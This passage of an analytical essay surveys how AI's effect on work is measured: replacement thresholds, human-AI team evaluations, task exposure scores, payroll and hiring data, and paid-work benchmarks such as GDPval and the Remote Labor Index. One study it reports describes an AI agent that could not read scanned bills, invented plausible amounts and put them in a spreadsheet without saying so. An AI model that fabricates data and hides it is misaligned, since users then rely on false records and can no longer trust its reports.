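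The curve also depends on the reviewers. The table assumes they catch ten of every eleven errors at any level of accuracy. Ali and colleagues expect reviewers to catch less than 70% of errors in fluent drafts with citations, and a smaller share as the drafts improve. If reviewers caught 70%, the accuracy needed at 10,000 invoices would rise from 78% to 91%, or from 89% to 97% with the limit on errors. A published curve should therefore include a measured catch rate.

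A bank can't release its credit files, so outsiders can't check its grading of a model's work on them. It could still publish its standards, costs and results, and a shared testing body could build artificial cases that resemble a sector's work. Private files have one advantage over public benchmarks, since a model is unlikely to have trained on documents that never left the bank.

Results also age quickly. Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 both came out in 2025, so the pilot's figures were already old when *EnterpriseVal* appeared in September 2026. Much of the curve would last longer, because wages, volumes and the cost of an error don't change with each new model. The evaluator would mainly have to update the model's price, its accuracy and the catch rate. Distinguishing two thresholds five points apart still requires about 196 graded items per measure. To save experts' time, *EnterpriseVal* has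 an AI grade every output and experts grade a random sample. It then uses the AI's error on that sample to correct the AI's average score.

The hardest objection to answer is that firms may publish only their successes. Fixing thresholds in advance and recording every later change would stop a firm from moving its standard, and a public register of planned evaluations would show which ones were never reported. Vendors' demonstrations are a poor substitute for such evaluations. In Ali and colleagues' trial of agent platforms, a panel gave nine supposedly separate scores after live demonstrations, and eight of them followed the total almost exactly, which suggests that the panel was mostly rating its overall impression. But a register works only if firms join it, and they have little reason to announce a failed handover or to tell competitors about a successful one. Unless a regulator or a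 large customer insists on seeing the failures too, published thresholds will probably make AI look more ready to take over work than it is.

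## The case for measuring people and AI working together

A company that knows when AI could take over its clerks' work still doesn't know which system would most help the clerks who stay. Some researchers think this help is more important to measure, because they expect people and AI to share most work. In their view, testing the AI alone measures the wrong thing, whether the result is a peak score or a threshold for replacement. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic usage figures in which 52% of tasks counted as assisting a person, up from 47% in 2025. That is a thin majority, and the users had already chosen tasks that suited the model.

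### Do tests of replacement steer developers?

The same researchers also object that testing whether AI can replace people encourages developers to build AI that does. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, warned that people whose work was no longer needed would have little bargaining power, and that their incomes would depend on whoever controlled the technology. Kulveit and colleagues think benchmarks push AI development towards this outcome. Researchers usually consider a problem solved when a system outperforms people without human help, so developers aim for that. They have less reason to make a model ask clarifying questions, admit uncertainty or help its user learn, because few benchmarks reward doing so.

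This argument assumes that doing a task and helping with it are different skills. If they were the same, training for one would improve the other, and it wouldn't matter which one developers measured. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found that they are at least partly different. Each model did work tasks itself and, separately, wrote advice for a weaker model doing the same tasks. Models' rankings on doing and advising were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks the model that did the task best wasn't the best adviser. Only one model's advice improved the weaker model's work on average. However, people might get more out of the same advice than a language model did, and language models also graded the results.

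Benchmarks plausibly influence what developers train for, but it is much less certain that they affect how much work employers automate. Kulveit and colleagues rely on economic theory for the effect on automation and give no case in which a new benchmark made a difference. Even if every benchmark tested a person working with the AI, developers would still have a commercial reason to sell systems that replace paid workers.

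### Comparing teams under two budgets

*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and the evaluator scores their joint result. The evaluator has to specify who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how the scoring works.

The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes two budgets. K is the number of tokens or amount of computing the model may use, and L is the number of minutes the person may spend. A team using model i then achieves a score of

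Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Setting L to zero gives the score of the model working alone, as in an ordinary benchmark, and setting K to zero gives the score of the person working alone. The evaluator can also report how much one more minute of the person's time adds to the score.

Suppose a council is choosing between two models for answering residents' complaints. Both get the same K. Graders score the replies out of 100, and the council sends only those that score at least 80.

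| Minutes of the officer's time (L) | Officer alone | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 70 | 55 |
| 10 | 30 | 74 | 74 |
| 20 | 55 | 77 | 82 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 88 |

Model A writes polished replies that the officer finds hard to improve. Model B produces questions about the case and marks uncertain points, so the officer's first ten minutes of work add 19 points to B's score and only 4 to A's. A scores higher without the officer, the two tie at ten minutes, and B scores higher at 20 and 40 minutes.

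Model A would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, and both models would fail a replacement test because neither reaches 80 alone. But the officer needs 40 minutes to reach 80 with A, which is no faster than working without AI, and would need about 18 minutes with B.

The replacement view covers part of this. An officer who spends two minutes checking a finished reply works in a team with a small L, and the invoice calculation included such minutes as the cost of checking. A centaur evaluation also covers arrangements in which the person supplies information or rewrites part of the result. It leaves out set-up costs and the loss from a bad reply, which the council would have to add before choosing.

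The Stanford lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations, but Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) have run one for programming, *CentaurEval*. Forty-five students and recent graduates each attempted four tasks, two of them with the coding assistant Copilot. They solved 18.9% of tasks alone and 31.1% with Copilot, while Copilot alone solved 0.7%. However, Luo and colleagues accepted only task designs that AI models almost always failed. This ensured that AI alone would score low, so the result doesn't show how often a person with AI would do better than either alone in ordinary programming.

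### Scoring the exchange in a company valuation

A team's score doesn't explain why one person got more out of the AI than another. *Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025) studied this by dividing the valuation of a company into 116 subtasks, from data collection to the final report, and mapping which subtasks had to be done before others. Ninety-three people with experience in finance and accounting reviewed the map. Then 34 freelancers spent up to ten hours each valuing a fictional tyre manufacturer with ChatGPT's help, and experienced graders marked their work subtask by subtask.

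Lepine and colleagues also scored the conversations in three ways. The usage score measures how much of ChatGPT's wording, meaning and numbers ended up in the report. The coherence score measures how far apart on the map the subtasks in one message are, and the diversity score measures the same distance for a question and its answer together. If an analyst asks about sales forecasts and the answer also covers the layout of the report, the diversity score rises.

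Another score estimates how far an answer is from what the analyst already has in mind. Each message has one unit of attention, divided equally among the subtasks it mentions. A subtask counts as familiar once it has received a quarter of a unit in total. If a message mentions eight subtasks, each gets only an eighth, so they have to come up again before they count as familiar. The score for a new subtask is its distance on the map from the nearest familiar one.

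Subtasks that came up in the conversation had 1.66 times the odds of a higher quality grade. Each extra step away from familiar material cut those odds by about 23%, which suggests that an assistant can do harm by volunteering ideas its user isn't ready for. These are only correlations, though. Everyone in the study had ChatGPT and chose what to ask it, so the study can't show how well the same analysts would have done without it.

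### Dividing the steps between people and agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents step by step. They set 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design and hired three freelancers for each. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers recorded actions and screens and used a language model to group them into named steps.

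People and agents mostly followed the same steps in the same order, but the agents wrote programs for almost everything, including design work. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude.

The agents' work was much worse than the freelancers', with success rates 32.5 to 49.5% lower, and some of their failures would be hard to spot. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. The cost figures don't include the checking needed to catch such failures. All four set-ups date from 2025, and the gap in quality has probably narrowed since.

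The freelancers could use their own AI tools, and about a quarter of the 48 did. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair its work. This is weak evidence for assistance over automation, because only about a dozen people used AI and three quarters of them used it for particular steps. The slowdown is therefore based on about three people, who Wang and colleagues suggest may also have been less expert.

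One proposal is to divide work by how easily a program can do each step. Agents would take steps like cleaning a spreadsheet, and people would keep those that depend on sight, such as reading scanned bills. Designing a logo falls in between, because a program could do it in principle but has no direct way to do it with the tools people use.

In one demonstration, the agent Manus had failed a data analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. Wang and colleagues already knew where the agent would get stuck, but a company would have to learn this from its own trials.

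The person and the agent shared the workflow here, but the agent replaced the person at the analysis step. A company that wants to divide work this way has to know which steps AI can take over, so it also needs the replacement test.

### When teams beat the better partner

If AI alone would do better than the team, the person's involvement is lowering the quality of the work. A fair test of teamwork therefore compares the team with whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a person scores 60 on a task, an AI scores 90, and the two together score 80. Working with the AI raises the person's score by 20 points, but the team still scores 10 points lower than the AI alone.

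This is roughly what experiments find on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found that teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of the two. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that in this earlier evidence, human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was already better.

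These averages cover very different tasks and ways of working together, and are weak evidence about any particular office. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Teams can fall behind because people overrule good advice or accept bad advice. They may also treat the AI's advice as a second opinion when it draws on the same information as their own. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mistake. Let H be the precision of the person's judgment, A the precision of the AI's, and λ the overlap between them. If the person gives the AI's advice the full weight that an independent opinion of that precision would deserve, the team beats the AI alone when

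H² + HA − 2λA² > 0

The team always wins when there is no overlap, but when λ is one half, it wins only while the AI is less than about 1.6 times as precise as the person. The team therefore eventually falls behind if the AI keeps improving and the person doesn't. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reports a similar "dominance trap" with very strong AI in clinical data, and links a team's advantage to whether each partner corrects the other's mistakes.

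Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better, even compared with the better partner working alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as in the Manus demonstration. People also gained more from AI that was stronger than they were, which weakens the steering claim because making AI better at doing tasks alone may also make it more helpful. Both patterns are exploratory, since the studies also differed in other ways.

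### Costs, skill and whether shared work lasts

Human studies are slow and expensive. The company valuations took up to 340 hours of paid work for one task and one AI product. Comparing five models this way, with new participants for each, could take 1,700 hours, and newer models might be released before grading was finished.

Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use cheap tests of the model alone for screening, simulated users while developers refine a design, and real participants only for systems close to deployment. They concede that simulated users probably show less fatigue, bias and variety than real people. But experiments with professionals are feasible. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes an experiment that randomly assigned professionals models trained with different amounts of computing and measured how much time they saved.

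The results also depend on who takes part. In the valuation study, putting more of ChatGPT's material into the report more than tripled the odds of a better grade for participants whose skill at using it was one standard deviation above average. For those one standard deviation below average, it cut the odds by about 18%. A small trial could favour a model simply because its users were more skilled. Random assignment reduces this risk if the groups are large enough, but a company's own staff may still differ from the participants. Kulveit and colleagues recommend first finding a way to measure people's skill at working with AI.

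Finally, the advantage of people and AI working together may not last. Coey (2026) writes that in chess, the best players with AI assistance beat both the best people and the best programs alone only from 2005 to around 2014. Luo and colleagues expect that better models will solve some of their programming tasks without help.

However, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a council also needs someone who knows the residents and can take responsibility for what it tells them. Cost may also keep people and AI sharing work for longer, since automating part of a task is often cheaper than automating all of it.

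Evaluators could find out by repeating a centaur evaluation with each new generation of models. When an extra minute of the officer's time no longer improves the reply, the council can consider handing the step to the AI. Evaluators would have to test the AI alone each time, and fewer than one in ten of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled include that comparison.

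## Do exposure scores predict which work AI takes over?

Because nobody can run a trial of every step in every workplace, economists often estimate where AI will change work from written job descriptions. They rate how much AI could help with each task in an occupation and average the ratings into an exposure score. These scores predict fairly well which work people use AI for, but they are much weaker evidence about which work people stop doing.

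### Building a score from a list of tasks

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated the work described in O*NET, which then listed 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a person needs for it, at the same quality. It scores 0.5 if halving the time would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Quality counts as the same if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with tasks that O*NET marks as core counting twice as much as those it marks as supplemental.

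Suppose an accounts clerk had only four tasks:

| Task | Type | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices with orders and receipts | core | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Write to suppliers about discrepancies | core | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Summarise the month's payments | supplemental | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch missing delivery notes from the warehouse | supplemental | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 | 4 |

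The clerk's exposure score is 4 divided by 6, or 0.67. The ratings measure time saved, so this score doesn't mean AI could do two thirds of the job. A clerk who writes a letter in five minutes instead of ten is still writing it. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure doesn't distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them.

The ratings can even rank tasks in the wrong order for predicting replacement. Matching invoices gets only 0.5 because the model would need a connection to the company's records, but an agent with that connection might take over the whole step. Writing to suppliers gets 1, although the clerk may always want to decide what the letter says.

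Saving time and replacing the worker are related. When Eloundou and colleagues checked their ratings, they found that halving the time a task takes corresponded closely to a model being able to do the core of the task, or nearly all of it. But whether an employer could hand the task to the model would also depend on the costs of checking its work, missed errors and set-up, which the ratings leave out.

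On these ratings, a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of tasks. With added software, the share rose to between 47% and 56%, so most of the exposure depended on software the raters had to imagine.

The raters were the researchers themselves and contractors experienced in reviewing model output, and most of them didn't work in the jobs they rated. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and its ratings matched the human ones about 66% of the time. The two sets agreed much better on whole occupations, presumably because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. That makes the scores more useful for comparing occupations than for deciding whether to hand a single step to AI.

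The human raters also mostly rated general activities, often without knowing which occupation each belonged to. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both an online merchant who emails a confirmation and a casino cashier who pays out chips in person. Because the method doesn't weight tasks by their importance to the job, barbers scored fairly high on exposure.

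### From possible use to observed use

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared the 2023 ratings with records of how people used Claude, the company's AI model. Tasks rated 0.5 or 1 make up only about half of the tasks in O*NET but accounted for 97% of the use. The ratings had therefore predicted the kinds of work people would use AI for.

But many highly rated tasks hardly appeared in the records. To measure how far use had caught up with the ratings, Massenkoff and McCrory built a second score, observed exposure. They count a task as covered if it has a rating above zero and enough work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with the model gets half weight. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the working time each takes.

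For the same clerk, the calculation might look like this:

| Task | Share of time | Use of Claude | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices with orders and receipts | 50% | too little to count | 0 | 0% |
| Write to suppliers about discrepancies | 25% | a person and Claude together | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Summarise the month's payments | 5% | automated | 1 | 5% |
| Fetch missing delivery notes from the warehouse | 20% | none | 0 | 0% |
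| Total | 100% | | | 17.5% |

Weighting the original ratings by time would lower the clerk's score from 67% to 55%. Replacing the ratings with observed use lowers it to 17.5%.

In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% but observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Thirty percent of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure.

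A task counts toward the 33% once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers still do it by hand, so the figure doesn't mean that AI does a third of the work. The records also identify the task but not the user's job. A manager who asks Claude for a short program therefore adds to the observed exposure of programmers, even though no programmer has handed any work to AI. In a later survey of Claude users by Anthropic (2026), 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

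The gap between 94% and 33% also doesn't measure work that AI is about to take. Some tasks may be missing from the records because models do them badly, and others because of legal limits, missing software or the need for a human check. Eloundou and colleagues gave authorising drug refills the top rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no use of Claude for it. However, Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

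Usage data from one company misses work done with other companies' models. A prescription system that ran on a competitor's model would not appear in Claude's records. If a bank's staff switched from Claude to ChatGPT, the observed exposure of bank jobs would fall even though the work had not changed. Anthropic's figures on programming interfaces, which companies use to build AI into their own software, cover only traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. They leave out firms that buy access to Claude through another company's cloud service, and some of those firms may have automated whole steps.

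### Do exposed occupations need fewer people?

If AI is taking over the work in exposed occupations, employers should eventually need fewer people in them. Anthropic compared observed exposure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. The theoretical ratings alone had no such relationship.

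This supports observed exposure only slightly, because it rests on projections rather than outcomes. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves note that official forecasts for occupations have added little to a simple extrapolation of past trends. They also cite a similar earlier exercise that identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

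Unemployment figures come closer to measuring an outcome. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Unemployment rose very slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. This is good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations, but AI can take over work without raising unemployment, since a firm can give AI one step of a clerk's job and move her to other work or wait for her to leave.

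The evidence of change in hiring is weaker. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The fall was barely statistically significant, and there was none among workers over 25. Young people who didn't get these jobs may have stayed in old ones, found different ones or returned to education. In copies of the paper from before 8 March, the chart of these rates has the two groups' labels reversed, according to TechInformed.

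It isn't clear how much exposure is enough to affect jobs. In what economists call the O-ring model, employment might change only once every task in a job is exposed to AI. If so, an occupation could have an average exposure score of 50% without any imminent change in employment.

### Asking whether employers would cut labour

A more demanding score would count a task only if employers had reason to use less labour on it. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tried to build such a score for 18,797 tasks in each of 124 countries. They count a task as exposed if existing technology could do a substantial part of it well, reliably and cheaply enough for typical employers in that country to reduce human labour on that part. They don't count a task if technology would help with it but leave the amount of labour much the same.

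This definition is much closer to workflow substitutability than one based on time saved. It also lets exposure vary with local conditions. For instance, processing payments to suppliers should be easier to automate where firms keep invoices and approvals in structured digital records. The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These figures cover all automation, including robots and ordinary software. AI is central to only about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest.

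For each exposed task, the Atlas also records whether technology would mainly substitute for workers, mainly support them, or plausibly do either. For roughly 45% to 55% of exposed tasks, either is plausible, depending on how employers organise the work. So even a score designed around labour savings doesn't establish whether technology would replace or assist workers in about half of the tasks it counts.

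Garg and colleagues used a single language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to assign all 2.3 million labels, and didn't ask employers. For each label, the model received general instructions, a short task title and the name of a country, but no figures for a particular firm's wages, volume of work or losses from errors. It would therefore be unable to give different labels to the two companies in the invoice example, where the same AI system saved money at 10,000 invoices and lost money at 2,000. It can only estimate what a typical employer would do, based on what it learned in training about employers, prices and software.

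A second model agreed with the first on whether a task was exposed in 75.1% of cases. Two raters who each marked a random half of the tasks as exposed would agree in 50%, so the labels reflect some shared judgment, but the models still disagreed on a quarter of the tasks. Their ratings were within one level on 95% of tasks, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level difference can change whether a task counts as exposed. Garg and colleagues also warn that models can agree because they share the same errors.

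Better evidence comes from surveys of firms. In Europe, adding the country-specific labels to an existing model improved its predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries. In a World Bank survey, the Atlas predicted firms' level of technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries. The predictions for each country didn't use that country's own results, so this is a fair test.

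But this tests whether firms use technology, not whether they use less labour. The link is also very weak for individual tasks. Across countries, a task's label had a standardised association of about 0.02 with its share of Claude use, compared with 0.19 for broader groups of activities.

A model's ratings can indicate where employers might find replacement worthwhile. To establish that employers would reduce labour, researchers would need to compare a sample of the labels with real firms' costs and staffing before and after a trial. Garg and colleagues also call for local evidence to validate individual labels. Until someone collects that evidence, the Atlas is best treated as a large set of informed guesses about the replacement condition.

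### What chat records count as automation

Records of actual use have the advantage of covering work that people did bring to an AI. The latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, from June 2026, classes a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. Examples include asking for a translation, or asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual. Kulveit and colleagues cited a figure of 52% of tasks as assistance, which was based on a similar classification of conversations.

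These categories describe how people divide the work within a conversation. The record usually ends before anyone checks the email, rewrites it or decides not to send it, so an "automated" conversation may be one small part of a step that a person still does. But an employee who spends an hour working closely with Claude on a design may be doing work the company would otherwise have paid an agency to do. The Index would count that as assistance, even though the agency lost the work.

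The choice of product also changes how much people delegate. When people produce a blog post in Claude's chat or its desktop tool, Cowork, the median conversation has 13 exchanges, while in Claude Code, a tool for longer tasks that the model carries out itself, the median session has one human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale, and attributes about two thirds of the difference to people delegating more of the same kinds of task. A company that switched from chat to Claude Code could therefore move from assistance towards automation in these figures while publishing the same posts, approved by the same editor.

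The June edition also includes a survey question that comes much closer to measuring replacement. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and the survey linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Estimates were higher in occupations with higher exposure scores, whether theoretical or observed, and generally fell between the two scores. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

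People can judge their own jobs in more detail than a rater working from a task title. But these respondents were regular Claude users. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. They may do harder work, or they may be better at noticing where AI fails. A worker's opinion that AI could do a task alone also doesn't show that an employer has let it do so.

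### Adoption and profit

Surveys of businesses cover more than one AI company's customers, but they usually ask broader questions. According to US Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. A firm that has automated its whole invoice process counts the same in these percentages as one whose manager occasionally drafts letters with a chatbot, so they can't be used to separate replacement from assistance.

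In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Profit is relevant to the replacement condition because handing a step to AI should save money. But profit can also rise because AI helps salespeople sell more, and a firm that successfully replaced a step might spend the savings on new software or lower prices. The 37% is evidence that many companies using AI don't yet see a financial gain from it, but it doesn't show how the others achieved theirs.

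### Young workers on the payroll

Payroll records show changes in employment that usage data and adoption surveys can't. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes the Canaries Dashboard, a joint project with the research arm of the payroll company ADP. The dashboard follows 25,000 firms, which in November 2022 employed 4.6 million of the workers it tracks. It ranks occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and compares how their employment has changed from ChatGPT's release to April 2026.

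| Workers | Yearly growth, least exposed occupations | Yearly growth, most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | 2.0% | −3.8% |

Over almost three and a half years, employment among young workers grew by about 7% in the least exposed occupations and fell by about 12% in the most exposed. The difference is smaller among older workers. A rating based on time saved is therefore related to where young people's employment is falling, even though it wasn't designed to measure replacement.

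The dashboard also compares employment with how people use Claude in each occupation. In occupations where a larger share of use is automated, employment of young workers has fallen or grown more slowly. The share of use that counts as assistance has no clear relationship with employment. Of the large datasets, this one comes closest to separating the effects of replacement and assistance.

The data still can't show replacement at any one firm. The automated share comes from Claude conversations across a whole occupation, while the payrolls come from firms that may not use Claude. The firms also don't represent the whole US economy, because the dashboard includes only those that stayed with ADP for the full five years.

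The dashboard extends *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The November 2025 version, since revised, found a 16% relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. The calculation controlled for firm-wide shocks, so general trouble at some employers is an unlikely explanation. The result also held after excluding technology firms or occupations that people can do remotely.

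Other researchers dispute the cause. Lambert and Schindler, cited in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's review of the evidence, attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged the use of AI. This is a serious problem for the replacement explanation, because if AI were replacing workers, the effect should be largest where AI does the most work.

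By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. They also found that exposed tasks disappeared from advertisements for junior jobs. The change in advertisements comes closer than the fall in employment to showing that AI took over work, because it concerns particular tasks. But a senior colleague may now be doing those tasks with AI's help.

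### Graduates without jobs, and jobs without graduates

Studies of recent graduates also seem to disagree. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in US graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the study included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates of the most exposed subjects. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

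Both findings can be true, because a computing graduate who takes a shop job is employed but earns less, and one who stops looking for work may not count as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons also cover graduates of all subjects, so a fall among the most exposed might not show up in the average. Neither study measures whether AI now does the work these graduates would have done.

Data from inside one company can connect jobs and AI use more closely. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of agents grew. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company also produced more code per person and processed more contracts, so this ratio does not mean that AI had replaced six sevenths of the labour. Checking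 the agents' work had become the limit, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Employers can also say directly why they hired fewer people. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and Neely (2026) summarises the results in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*. Two thirds of the companies had cut back on hiring because of AI, but only two gave an example of a worker who lost their job because the company eliminated the position. Most of the cuts in hiring were at companies that planned to grow with their existing staff. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

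A vendor interviewing its own customers is likely to hear from companies that found AI useful, so these proportions may not apply to businesses in general. But the interviews contain details that large datasets lack. One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. The agent replaced human work at an identifiable step, a change that would not appear in unemployment figures or layoff counts.

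Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query databases themselves. The AI assisted the executives, but it also eliminated jobs that analysts could have applied for. Claude's records would show someone getting help with a query, and the company's payroll would be a few people smaller than it otherwise would have been, but nothing would connect the two.

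## Do tests built from paid work show that AI can replace the worker?

Hiring plans and payrolls seldom show which work an employer gave to AI. Several research groups instead give AI systems work that people do for pay and judge the results by a professional's standard. The best published scores range from about one success in ten on one test to three in four on another. These scores are good evidence of how well AI can produce finished reports, drawings and records. They are weaker evidence about whether it can replace the people who produce them, because the testers usually settle part of the job before the AI starts.

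### GDPval and the blind comparison

For its *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output and chose 44 occupations within them, those with the highest total wages among occupations that consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks that drew on work they had done themselves. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished result. In one that Brand and Burnham describe, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to turn a price list into a quote for a client that meets World Health Organization standards. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

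For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled results. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest when the test launched in 2025, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

That 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, so graders preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the professional's. A second professional of equal skill who tied as often would win 43% and lose 43%, for a score of 57%. The model's result is already ten months old.

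Presentation explains part of the result. GPT-5 did best on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1, which did best on layout and visual polish, came first overall. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work thoroughly, including by looking at images of its own pages. This removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDF files. The blinding was also imperfect, because some models had recognisable styles and Grok occasionally named itself.

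Clients care about layout too, so this doesn't invalidate the score. But the score counts a slightly dull slide deck and a quote with the wrong price as one loss each, so a company that wants to hand a step over to AI needs to know how bad the other 26% of results were.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a variant called GDPval-AA on the 220 public tasks. An AI model (Gemini 3 Pro, as of February) compares the work of two other models, and the wins and losses determine each model's Elo rating, the kind used in chess. The comparisons don't include the professionals' work, so a group of models that all fell short of professionals could have the same ratings as a group that all surpassed them. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA in February, and Brand and Burnham suggest it might have scored above 74% with human graders, but this is a guess because nobody can convert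 the rating into a percentage.

Some of the tasks are also getting easier over time. More than half depend on web research, and about 5% assume a date that has since passed. For example, forecasting the energy market for the first half of 2025 takes less skill now that the period is over.

### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that clients paid for. Its builders gathered 550 past projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept the 240 that were complete and of professional quality. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specific instruments.

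In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI passes a project if a majority think that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Two newer versions of Fable have come out since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

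Fable 5's score represents about 38 successful projects, so few that luck alone could shift it by four or five points either way. The first reported score was 16.1%, based on only 218 projects. US export controls had interrupted the run, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Fable had failed the other 22 projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the other models.

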